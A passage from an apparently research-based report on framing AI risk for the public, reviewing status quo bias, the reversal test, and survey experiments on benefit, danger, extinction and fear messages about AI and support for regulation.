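So writing "60% or above" into a policy does not by itself give companies the incentive that the known threshold gave the students. Sixty per cent is only today's figure, and a company that doubts 59% would cause any sudden harm can treat the minimum as optional. Legislators could create a real threshold, though, by attaching a penalty to it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this for the climate, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For AI, a law might bar a video platform from carrying political advertising if it leaves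 more than a fixed share of fake videos unlabelled. Everyone would know the limit because the legislature had set it.

Intermediate limits may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which groups also had to reach a lower threshold halfway through the game, which modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. A plan to keep trust at 60% for ten years could likewise include a check every two years.

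The games come close to comparing a limit with a general danger, but they varied the stakes. Players with an uncertain threshold bought 77 chips per group, compared with 49 for players without a threshold, and Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that framing the climate talks around "dangerous" change had been an advantage. But only the players with a threshold faced a loss of €15, so the result shows that people respond to a possible catastrophe. The threshold research doesn't include a test of wording, which would tell everyone the same facts about warming, ask one group about "keeping warming below 2°C" and another about "preventing dangerous climate change", and measure support for the same carbon tax.

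*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* discusses actors whose best choice depends on what others do, such as a large emitter like China or the United States, which has a reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will. Governments and AI companies can be in that position, but a voter who answers a survey about AI regulation loses nothing by supporting a limit that no one will meet.

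### Sticking with the present option

The words "where it is now" in a level description may also appeal to a wish for things to stay the same. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people given a series of decisions stuck with the existing option more often than its merits could explain. University staff showed the same pattern when choosing health insurance and pensions. Loss aversion is one possible reason.

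The effect has replicated fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021) reports two preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans in advance) with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. The researchers repeated four of the original decisions and found strong support for the bias in three: dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing between jobs at colleges. The budget decision is the most like a policy judgment.

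Samuelson and Zeckhauser use "status quo" to mean an option people can choose, which is to do nothing or stand by an earlier decision. A bias towards that option does not necessarily favour describing an AI risk as a level to maintain. In the trust example, doing nothing lets the share fall from 60% to 50%, and keeping it at 60% takes a new law. Someone with a strong status quo bias might therefore agree warmly with the goal "keep trust where it is now" and then reject the law because it is new. A study that asked only about the goal would miss that rejection.

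### Is keeping a level harder than raising it?

People also have to believe that a law can hold the level. *Attainment versus maintenance goals* (Stamatogiannakis, Chattopadhyay and Chakravarti, 2018) compared goals of keeping something as it is with goals of improving it. In the first study, 305 people rated how hard it would be to reach various goals for school grades, savings and tennis. As with "at or above 60%", ending higher than the target counted as success. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated keeping the present level as harder (3.23) than making a small improvement (2.82), but easier than making a large one (3.87), so they did notice the size of the step when it was big enough.

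Anyone who improves a little also keeps what they had, so a small improvement cannot be easier than staying at the same level. A second study suggests why people thought it was. Participants who judged a small improvement mostly wrote about how little was needed. Those who judged a goal of staying at the same level rarely mentioned that nothing had to change. They thought more about circumstances, such as an emergency that would use up savings.

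In a third study, the result also depended on whether circumstances were described as favourable or unfavourable. Keeping the level scored 1.98 for difficulty in favourable circumstances and 3.93 in unfavourable ones, while small improvements scored 2.46 and 3.39. Keeping the level therefore seemed harder than improving it slightly only when circumstances were unfavourable.

In the trust example, readers see a forecast that fake videos will lower trust by ten points, followed by a request that the government keep trust at 60%. This deliberately combines a goal of maintaining a level with unfavourable conditions. Readers may well doubt that any law could keep trust at that level, which would lower the policy's perceived efficacy, the belief that it would work. A goal of 61%, though higher, might sound more achievable. It might also sound more worthwhile, since people in a fourth study expected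 more satisfaction from an improvement.

In that fourth study, participants saw both goals side by side, and their judgments of difficulty reversed. They rated the small improvement as harder (3.02) than keeping the level (2.43). A goal of keeping the level could therefore look ambitious to a voter who reads about it in a single leaflet, but easy to a parliamentary committee comparing two bills.

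These judgments affected decisions about money. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues offered 233 people, who had just read about a weak economy, a choice between a bank account with a safe bonus and one that paid double if they met a condition. The safe account was chosen by 31% when the condition was to keep their balance at least level, and by 19% when it was to raise the balance by at least $1, which is slightly harder. Among 628 online workers who could bet a bonus on their own working hours, 36% declined to bet on keeping their hours level and 27% declined to bet on adding one minute.

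Several of the studies found the effect, but the same team ran all of them, using workers on one online platform. The studies also concern personal goals, whereas a voter might respond to a difficult public goal by wanting to spend more on it. Because they compare keeping a level with improving it, they can't show whether "keep trust at 60%" sounds harder than "prevent trust from falling". Still, they are a reason to doubt that Sahn and colleagues' result for policy wording, which came from promised improvements, also holds for keeping a level.

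### Protecting a way of life

Some people are more inclined than others to defend the existing social order, a tendency psychologists call system justification. It often goes with resistance to environmental policy. In 2010 Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith reported that people who preferred the status quo responded more favourably to environmental protection when they presented it as a way of preserving the American way of life.

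This is the closest environmental research comes to a message about maintaining something, though it doesn't specify a numerical level to maintain. Later evidence is mixed. Jylhä, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, ran a preregistered close replication with 567 people. When they made all participants feel dependent on their country, they found no evidence that the message changed the link between system justification and environmental intentions. But Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) reported success with a similar message in a large, nationally representative American sample. Jost also worked on the original study, so a success by an independent team would be more reassuring, though his involvement doesn't count against the result.

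Related ideas have replicated poorly. Researchers had suggested that conservatives care more about the environment when a message compares the environment's present state with its past instead of its future. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation* reports two large replications that found only limited and inconsistent evidence of this. Voit and others (2026) also failed to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives by presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values, according to *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications.

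Even if the preservation message works, it is hard to tell which part of it is effective. Mason and colleagues presented environmental measures as both patriotic and necessary to maintain the American way of life. This is emphasis framing, and the appeal to patriotism could succeed without mentioning preservation. To separate the two appeals, someone adapting the message to AI would need one version that calls a law patriotic, one that says it will preserve the present way of life, and one that says both.

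### Which present would people keep?

Climate campaigners can assume that people who want to keep their way of life would prefer a stable climate. With AI, it is less obvious what keeping things as they are would mean, because society, the law and the technology can't all stay the same.

| What should stay as it is | Example | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Present society | 60% of adults trust election results, and people keep the kinds of jobs they have | new laws on fake videos, perhaps limits on replacing workers |
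| Present rules | companies need no new licence to release an AI system | no new regulation |
| Present pace of development | AI systems improve next year as fast as they did this year | neither a pause nor subsidies to speed things up |

A teacher who wants pupils to keep writing their own essays and a software founder who wants to keep releasing products without a licence could both agree that things should stay as they are. But the teacher would probably support new restrictions on AI, and the founder would probably oppose them. An American official might instead think first of keeping the country's lead over China.

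The present pace of AI progress is especially awkward to preserve because it is a rate of change. If AI keeps improving at today's speed, it will soon be unlike today's AI, and society may be different too. Keeping today's AI systems would instead require halting development. A survey question about "keeping AI as it is now" could therefore attract both supporters of a ban on further development and people who simply want no new laws. The level version in the trust example avoids this problem by naming one quantity, whereas a promise to protect "our way of life from AI" is too vague to avoid it.

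### The reversal test

Another question is whether the present level deserves protection. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for status quo bias, using a debate about technology that would raise human intelligence. People who think that raising some quantity would be bad overall should consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present value is about the best one. LessWrong's *reversal test* gives lifespan as an example: people who object to longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think that the current length is ideal. Most quantities could take many values and only a few of those can be the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

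In an invented benefits office, AI drafts the decisions and staff check 30% of them before they go out. A manager opposes cutting the share to 20%, because more mistakes would reach claimants. The test is to ask her about raising it to 40%. If she opposes that as well, because claimants would wait longer, she needs a reason to think that 30% is about right. The office may have tried other shares and found that checking more than 30% catches few extra mistakes, or any change might require months of retraining. Bostrom and Ord accept that preferring the status quo is often justified. But if her only answer is that the office has always checked 30%, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her view.

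The test gives a different outcome for trust in election results. Few people would object to a rise from 60% to 70%, as long as the elections were honest, so someone who opposes a fall has nothing to explain. But the test raises the question of why the goal should be 60% and not 70%. One answer might be that a law on fake videos can stop a decline but can't win over people who already distrusted elections.

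Philosophers disagree about how widely Bostrom and Ord's test applies. Clarke (2016) argues that it needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

Researchers could build a similar comparison into a survey. One group would read that trust has stood at 60% for years and will fall to 50% unless the government funds a programme. The other would read that trust has stood at 50% for years and will rise to 60% if the government funds it. In both cases, trust will be 60% with the programme and 50% without it. If the first group would spend more, people will pay extra to keep a level because it is the present one. But readers might also infer other differences from the two histories, such as worse elections where trust has long been low.

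## Experiments that present AI as a benefit or as a danger

A few research teams have run survey experiments about AI itself, usually by giving some people a text about its dangers and others a text about its benefits. None of the texts was about keeping something at its present level. The experiments are still relevant because a threat description mentions only harm, while a level description such as "AI could raise or lower that share" also allows for benefits. They give an idea of how much difference hearing about benefits can make.

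### Four messages about AI and energy

In 2025 Brodeur and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 2,142 of them. A control group of 426 answered the questions without reading anything first. The rest first read one of four short texts about AI and the environment. Two texts were positive and two negative, and in each pair one credited its figures to scientists and the other to the news.

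The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text described how much electricity AI consumes. Adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much as Ireland uses, and AI servers worldwide could come to need as much as the Netherlands or Argentina uses.

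Participants answered on sliders that ran from −100 to 100. The changes in the table are differences from the control group, adjusted for characteristics such as age, earlier use of AI and trust in scientists.

| Question | Control group's average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment negatively or positively? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
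| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government financially support AI-enabled heating, ventilation and air conditioning? | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The published standard errors imply that the answers to each question had a standard deviation of 50 to 60 points. The negative text therefore shifted beliefs by about 0.5 standard deviations and views on regulation by only about 0.1.

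Some of the policy results are statistically weak. The 4.2-point fall in support for regulation is not significant at the 5% level. The 5.4-point rise is significant only in a one-sided test, which Brodeur and colleagues used because they had predicted the direction of the change in advance. The ordinary two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, gives p = 0.053. Without the adjustments, the rise shrinks to 4.9 points (p = 0.10), and the fall in support for subsidies shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.6, which could easily be chance. The 15.4-point rise in support for subsidies is significant in either test, with or without the adjustments.

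With a control group of this size, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.16 or more on regulation, so its results for two effects of around 0.1 were likely to be inconclusive. The direct comparison between the positive and negative texts is clearer. Their readers ended up 9.7 points apart on regulation (p < 0.001), or about d = 0.19, close to the typical gap between two forms of a message that O'Keefe and Hoeken found in their review. A campaigner choosing between these two texts would have good reason to think the choice matters a little.

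Attributing the figures to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when the source was a scientist and by 3.3 points when it was a journalist, but chance could easily produce that gap. The source had a clear effect on only one question, which was whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

### Why beliefs moved more than views on regulation

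The question about beliefs came close to asking readers to repeat the text. Readers first used a slider to report what the text claimed about AI's effect on the environment. Their average answers were above +70 for the positive texts and below −70 for the negative ones. Soon afterwards, they gave their own opinion on the same kind of slider, and the two groups differed by 50 points, roughly a third of the gap between their ratings of the texts. So readers did not simply copy what they had read, but some of the shift may still come from repeating it.

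Judging regulation takes more thought. A reader who now believes that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland still has to decide whether that is too much, whether rules for AI companies would reduce it, and whether the reduction would justify the drawbacks of those rules. The text did not help with any of these questions.

Another possible explanation is that most people already supported regulation, which left little room for a rise. This can't fully explain the result, because the positive text could have lowered support by more than 140 points but lowered it by about four. Perhaps the positive text also contained an argument for government action, since most of the savings it promised depended on energy policy.

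Dividing each change in policy support by the change in beliefs that the same text produced gives a rough measure of how much support moved per point of belief. The result is about a fifth of a point for regulation with either text and for subsidies with the negative text, but three-quarters of a point for subsidies with the positive text. This is probably because the positive text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for heating and cooling them, as Brodeur and colleagues also suggest.

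People's plans as consumers followed a similar pattern. Those who had read about buildings became more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, but did not plan to use chatbots any more or less. The negative text named ChatGPT and Google searches, and its readers planned to use chatbots less (by 9.3 points), while their interest in the appliances did not clearly change. One exception to the pattern was that the text about buildings also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

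If this pattern holds for other risks, then when a warning about fake videos raises support for rules on them, most of the increase would come from naming the cause. In that case, a description of a level to maintain might raise support just as much if it named the same cause.

### Two sets of facts

Brodeur and colleagues call their positive texts gain-framed and their negative texts loss-framed. But the texts contain different facts, so this is emphasis framing. For example, AI could both save energy in buildings and use a great deal of electricity in data centres.

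A test of gain and loss wording would tell one group that using AI in buildings would cut energy use by 8%, and the other that not using it would mean missing an 8% cut. Judging by the health research on such paired messages, the two groups' beliefs would differ by much less than 50 points.

The negative text could also have described a level to maintain without new facts about electricity, for instance through a request that the government keep AI's annual consumption at or below Ireland's. Comparing that request with one to prevent AI from using as much electricity as whole countries would have addressed this report's question more directly.

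The participants may also have thought better of AI than most Americans do. About 18% paid for a chatbot, and the control group leaned slightly towards expecting AI to help the environment. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a national poll published that October, found that Americans were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to do more harm than good to the environment as to expect the reverse, and that 41% were very or extremely concerned. The questions differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a warning about electricity should have less effect on people who have already heard it.

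### "Social progress" and "Pandora's box"

An older experiment used more closely matched texts. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. All participants read a short definition of AI. Some then read a "social progress" sentence, which reported the view that AI can make people safer, improve their lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which reported the view that AI is full of dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither.

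Both sentences are about AI in general, rather than one being about air conditioning and the other about chatbots. They also each make three claims and attribute them to what "some say". This is still emphasis framing, because solving the world's problems is not the reverse of ending humanity.

Participants rated how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the ratings for the ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

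| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| "Social progress" only | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| "Pandora's box" only | 2.41 |

Only the gap between "social progress" and "Pandora's box" was statistically significant, with a published effect size of d = 0.17. Neither sentence alone produced a clear change from the control group. The gap could come from the frightening sentence lowering support for AI, but small effects in opposite directions from the two sentences would explain it equally well. Without the control group, a reader might have considered only the first explanation.

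In these experiments, the people who read both sentences come closest to readers of a level description that allows for movement in either direction. Their score did not differ clearly from any other group's. With roughly 500 people in each group, though, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.18, and the gap between "both" and "Pandora's box" was 0.14 points, or about d = 0.15. The result therefore doesn't show that mentioning both sides cancels the effect of a warning.

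### What the pictures added

Bingaman and colleagues also randomly varied the pictures. Participants saw an Amazon speaker with Apple's Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference on average, but the effect of the sentences depended on which picture came with them (p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about social progress and saw the speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the Pandora's box sentence and saw the film villains.

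The difference of about half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if the sentences and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The interaction is probably real, but smaller than the half-point difference suggests.

One explanation Bingaman and colleagues offer is that many people knew too little about AI to tell what the pictures implied without a sentence explaining them. That was more plausible in 2020 than in October 2025, when 48.6% of 2,519 American adults surveyed considered AI very or extremely risky for society, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026). Someone who already holds that view may understand a picture of the Terminator without a caption and learn little from another sentence about AI's dangers. The effect of d =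 0.17 is therefore best read as a result about 2020.

### When everyone reads both sides

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and introduced each area with a few sentences about its possible benefits and risks. The experiment may not settle how far talk of risks affects what people want from AI policy.

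But all respondents read the same introduction to each area. On the workplace, for instance, they read that some people expect higher productivity and growth while others worry about lost jobs. Because the researchers did not vary the risks or benefits between respondents, the experiment cannot show whether doing so would change anyone's preference between safety and innovation.

The researchers instead varied the policies, asking respondents to compare nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. The proposals also differed in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being preferred by 12.5 percentage points, about four times the effect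 of either other feature.

The size of this preference hardly varied by area, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare, although the introductions named risks as different as unemployment, invasions of privacy and an arms race. If the particular risks in a text made a large difference, one might expect a wider spread. This is weak evidence, though, because the three areas also differ in many other ways, which could hide an effect of the text.

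Countries differed far more. The preference for safety was 22 points in the United Kingdom and 21 in Germany, compared with 3 in India and 1 in China, where it was not clearly different from zero. A wording that works in one country may therefore reach people with quite different priorities in another.

Respondents also rated each proposal separately from 1 to 7, and a safety goal raised the rating by only 0.22 points. Even proposals to promote innovation scored above the midpoint. People broadly approved of both goals and showed a clear preference only when they had to choose. A study comparing threat and level descriptions could likewise miss a difference in priorities if it measured only approval.

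### Does seeing more risk mean wanting more regulation?

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This does not show that a threat description would strengthen that preference by making AI look riskier, because people were not randomly assigned to see AI as risky. Those who did also trusted technology companies less (a correlation of −0.37), and their distrust might explain both their view of AI and their preference for safety.

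In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seeing AI as a risk was also only weakly correlated (0.11) with agreeing that AI requires regulation in general. With country, education and other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI as a risk were the most likely to want regulation, and those who saw it as an opportunity were more likely to want it than those who saw it as neither. Many people seem to want rules for AI because they think it matters, even if they don't fear it.

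This makes the results from Brodeur and colleagues less surprising. Many people who expect good things from AI still want it regulated, so a text can change how harmful people think AI is without much changing their support for regulation.

The phrase "people's safety against AI harms" contains both descriptions. Safety is a level that a government can try to maintain, and AI harms are a threat. A future version of the experiment could separate the two, with some proposals aiming to "prevent AI from harming people" and others to "keep people as safe from AI as they are today". The rest of the choice task could stay the same.

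### Spending public money

Two of the experiments asked about spending public money, in both cases on AI rather than on protection from it. Brodeur and colleagues asked about subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled heating and cooling. Their results show that a text about what a technology could achieve can make people considerably keener to subsidise it, but not whether a warning would make them keener to pay for safety inspectors.

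The question about research funding is harder to interpret. Someone who fears AI might oppose public funding for AI research because it could make AI more powerful, or support it in the hope of making AI safer. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers with those on developing and banning AI, so the combined score doesn't show how the warning affected views on funding alone.

Warnings could well have opposite effects on support for spending to develop AI and support for spending to guard against its harms. A text about fake videos might lower support for a grant to companies that make video-generating AI and raise support for a public laboratory that detects fake videos. A researcher who asked only about "government funding for AI" might then find no effect, even though readers had changed their minds about both kinds of spending.

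None of these experiments made respondents divide a fixed budget. Respondents could move a slider towards a subsidy without giving anything up, and could also support every other subsidy. The choice between pairs of proposals was stricter because respondents had to give up one to have the other, but neither proposal had a stated price.

Researchers could easily add a budget question that asks respondents to divide an imaginary £100 million between detecting fake videos, auditing elections, hospitals and roads. Suppose readers of a threat description gave £15 million to detection and readers of a level description gave £10 million. If the extra £5 million came from hospitals and roads, the threat description would have made trust in elections a higher priority. If it came from election audits, the threat description would only have changed which way of protecting that trust people preferred.

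## Extinction warnings, fear and hope

Critics of extinction warnings think public attention is limited, so talk of extinction distracts from biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already poses risks.

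Extinction warnings are the most extreme kind of threat description, so experiments with them are a good test of whether threats make people neglect other problems or frighten them into wanting stronger measures.

### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim with three preregistered survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

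The researchers randomly assigned each of the 10,800 participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with a short opening text under each. One group's headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

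Participants then judged catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how likely the outcome is within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers.

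| Judgment | Study and scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
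| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

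The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising ratings by 6% to 7% of the full range on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, ratings rose by only about 3% of the range, which could be due to chance.

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, the one for the harms' impact in Study 2. In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly.

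### Sixty-nine hypotheses

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had affected nothing, a 5% threshold would still have produced three or four "significant" results on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would have been 97%.

Correcting for this means increasing each p-value to allow for the other tests. The simplest method multiplies it by the number of tests, so with the 24 hypotheses of Study 3, a p-value of 0.04 would become 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi used a less strict correction, which raised 0.04 to 0.25.

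A correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss, so it is a less cautious choice for someone claiming there is no effect than for someone claiming to have found one. The 0.42-point fall would have counted as strong evidence of distraction on its own, and it only just missed the 5% threshold after correction. Its failure to recur is a better reason to doubt it.

Even so, the published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the results for impact in the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so a small distraction effect is still possible. The two results also differ by more than chance would easily produce. It might matter that half the people in Study 2 were British, or that each participant rated only one statement about present harms, whereas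 the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

To show that any distraction is too small to matter, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If they chose 0.3 points, Study 3 alone would rule out a fall that large, but the average of the two studies would not. The case against distraction is stronger for perceived capability, because extinction headlines, if anything, made AI seem more capable of causing present harms.

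The article's title is thus a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Attention outside a survey

Participants could rate every danger at 10 without giving anything up, but a newspaper has only one front page. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend the same month on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but not as an answer to who sets the agenda, where funding goes and what regulators look at.

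Some other questions in the experiments came closer to a choice between problems. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank AI's effects, rate the importance of other social issues, and say whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2 they also asked about support for AI policies. But their main article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines changed what people wanted the government to do. The data are public, so another researcher could work this out.

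*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of the distraction claim, which holds that talk of extinction makes politicians focus on future dangers and that this focus then reduces their efforts against present ones. The paper finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

Events in 2023 mostly fit that conclusion. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The British government's AI safety summit in November fits the critics' view better, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with dangers related to extinction.

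None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT. Campaigners against present harms might have received even more money and attention if nobody had mentioned extinction, or less if the warnings brought new people to the subject.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues for the second possibility, on the grounds that there is no reason why learning about one danger of AI should make the others look smaller. The post overstates the evidence when it describes the results as a clear rise in concern about present harms, because the rises in Study 3 were no longer statistically significant after correction. One reader objected that the argument may hold only for people who know little about the subject, because committed campaigners on each side often dismiss the other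 side's worries. That is plausible, and it matters for policy if legislators hear more from campaigners than from people who answer online surveys.

Participants thought catastrophe much less likely than present harms, which may weaken extinction warnings. Extinction was also the worst-performing theme in the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article

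Reading five headlines is a brief exposure to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much larger changes after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But there was no comparison group, and the people who chose to attend were not typical, as their median estimate of 50% before the talk shows. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less, which suggests that much of the effect came from new information.

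Roniger studied emotion more closely in an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixed one or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

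| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the risk from AI? (1 to 7) | the fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one regulates medicines? | all three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them |
| Should developers pause some AI work for six months? | the fearful article raised support most |
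| Do you plan to read more or talk to others about the risks? | the fearful and hopeful articles both raised intentions slightly |

Among readers of the fearful article, 9% gave the existential risk from AI the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. These readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating.

Yet the fearful article had no clear advantage in support for regulation, which was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article. With about 300 people in each group, Roniger could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more. The typical difference between two forms of a message is about 0.2, so one article may well have won more support for a regulator than another.

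Other surveys also suggest that fear is more strongly linked to support for stopping AI than to support for regulating it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seeing AI as a risk was only weakly linked to wanting regulation. But in the American survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), perceived risk and trust were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing AI and for banning some kinds of it. People who like AI but want rules for it are unlikely to want to stop it.

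The content of Roniger's articles may also have mattered, apart from the feelings they produced. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on AI safety has a reason to think a pause is unnecessary, but may also think a regulator could make good use of the researchers' methods. This is emphasis framing again, because the articles gave readers different facts.

In Roniger's analysis, fear plays a larger role in support for regulation than the averages suggest. People who reported more fear were also more likely to support regulation. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its readers finding it more credible and being more confident that regulation would work. But the study randomized only which article people read, not what they felt or believed afterwards. A person who trusted the government from the start would probably expect regulation to work,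 and support it, after reading any of the three articles.

The study's main limitation is that it used only one article for each emotion. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but a vivid example or a dull paragraph in one of them could still explain part of the result. Several articles per emotion would have helped rule this out. Roniger also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results with some caution.

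No participant in the experiment read about a level to maintain. The result for regulation is still encouraging for writers who prefer "keep" to "prevent", because it suggests that a text about AI risk can win support for a regulator without being as frightening as possible.

### Fear works better with a remedy

Roniger's explanation for the hopeful article's success resembles the extended parallel process model, a theory from health communication. Kim Witte proposed it in 1992 to describe how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

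People who believe that a threat is serious and that a remedy would work deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who see a serious threat but no good remedy manage their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the danger, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that an extinction warning will win support for a law among readers who think the law could help, but may lead others to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

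Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people works at all. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, they agree much more that telling people how to cope with the threat helps.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of d = 0.29. Fear itself rose by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it, so a large increase in fear goes with a fairly modest increase in persuasion.

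*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examines what the messages told people about the remedy. This meta-analysis covers 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and its outcomes are intentions and behaviour.

| What the frightening message included | Comparisons | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| a statement that the recommended action works | 81 | 0.35 |
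| no information on whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| a statement that it may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

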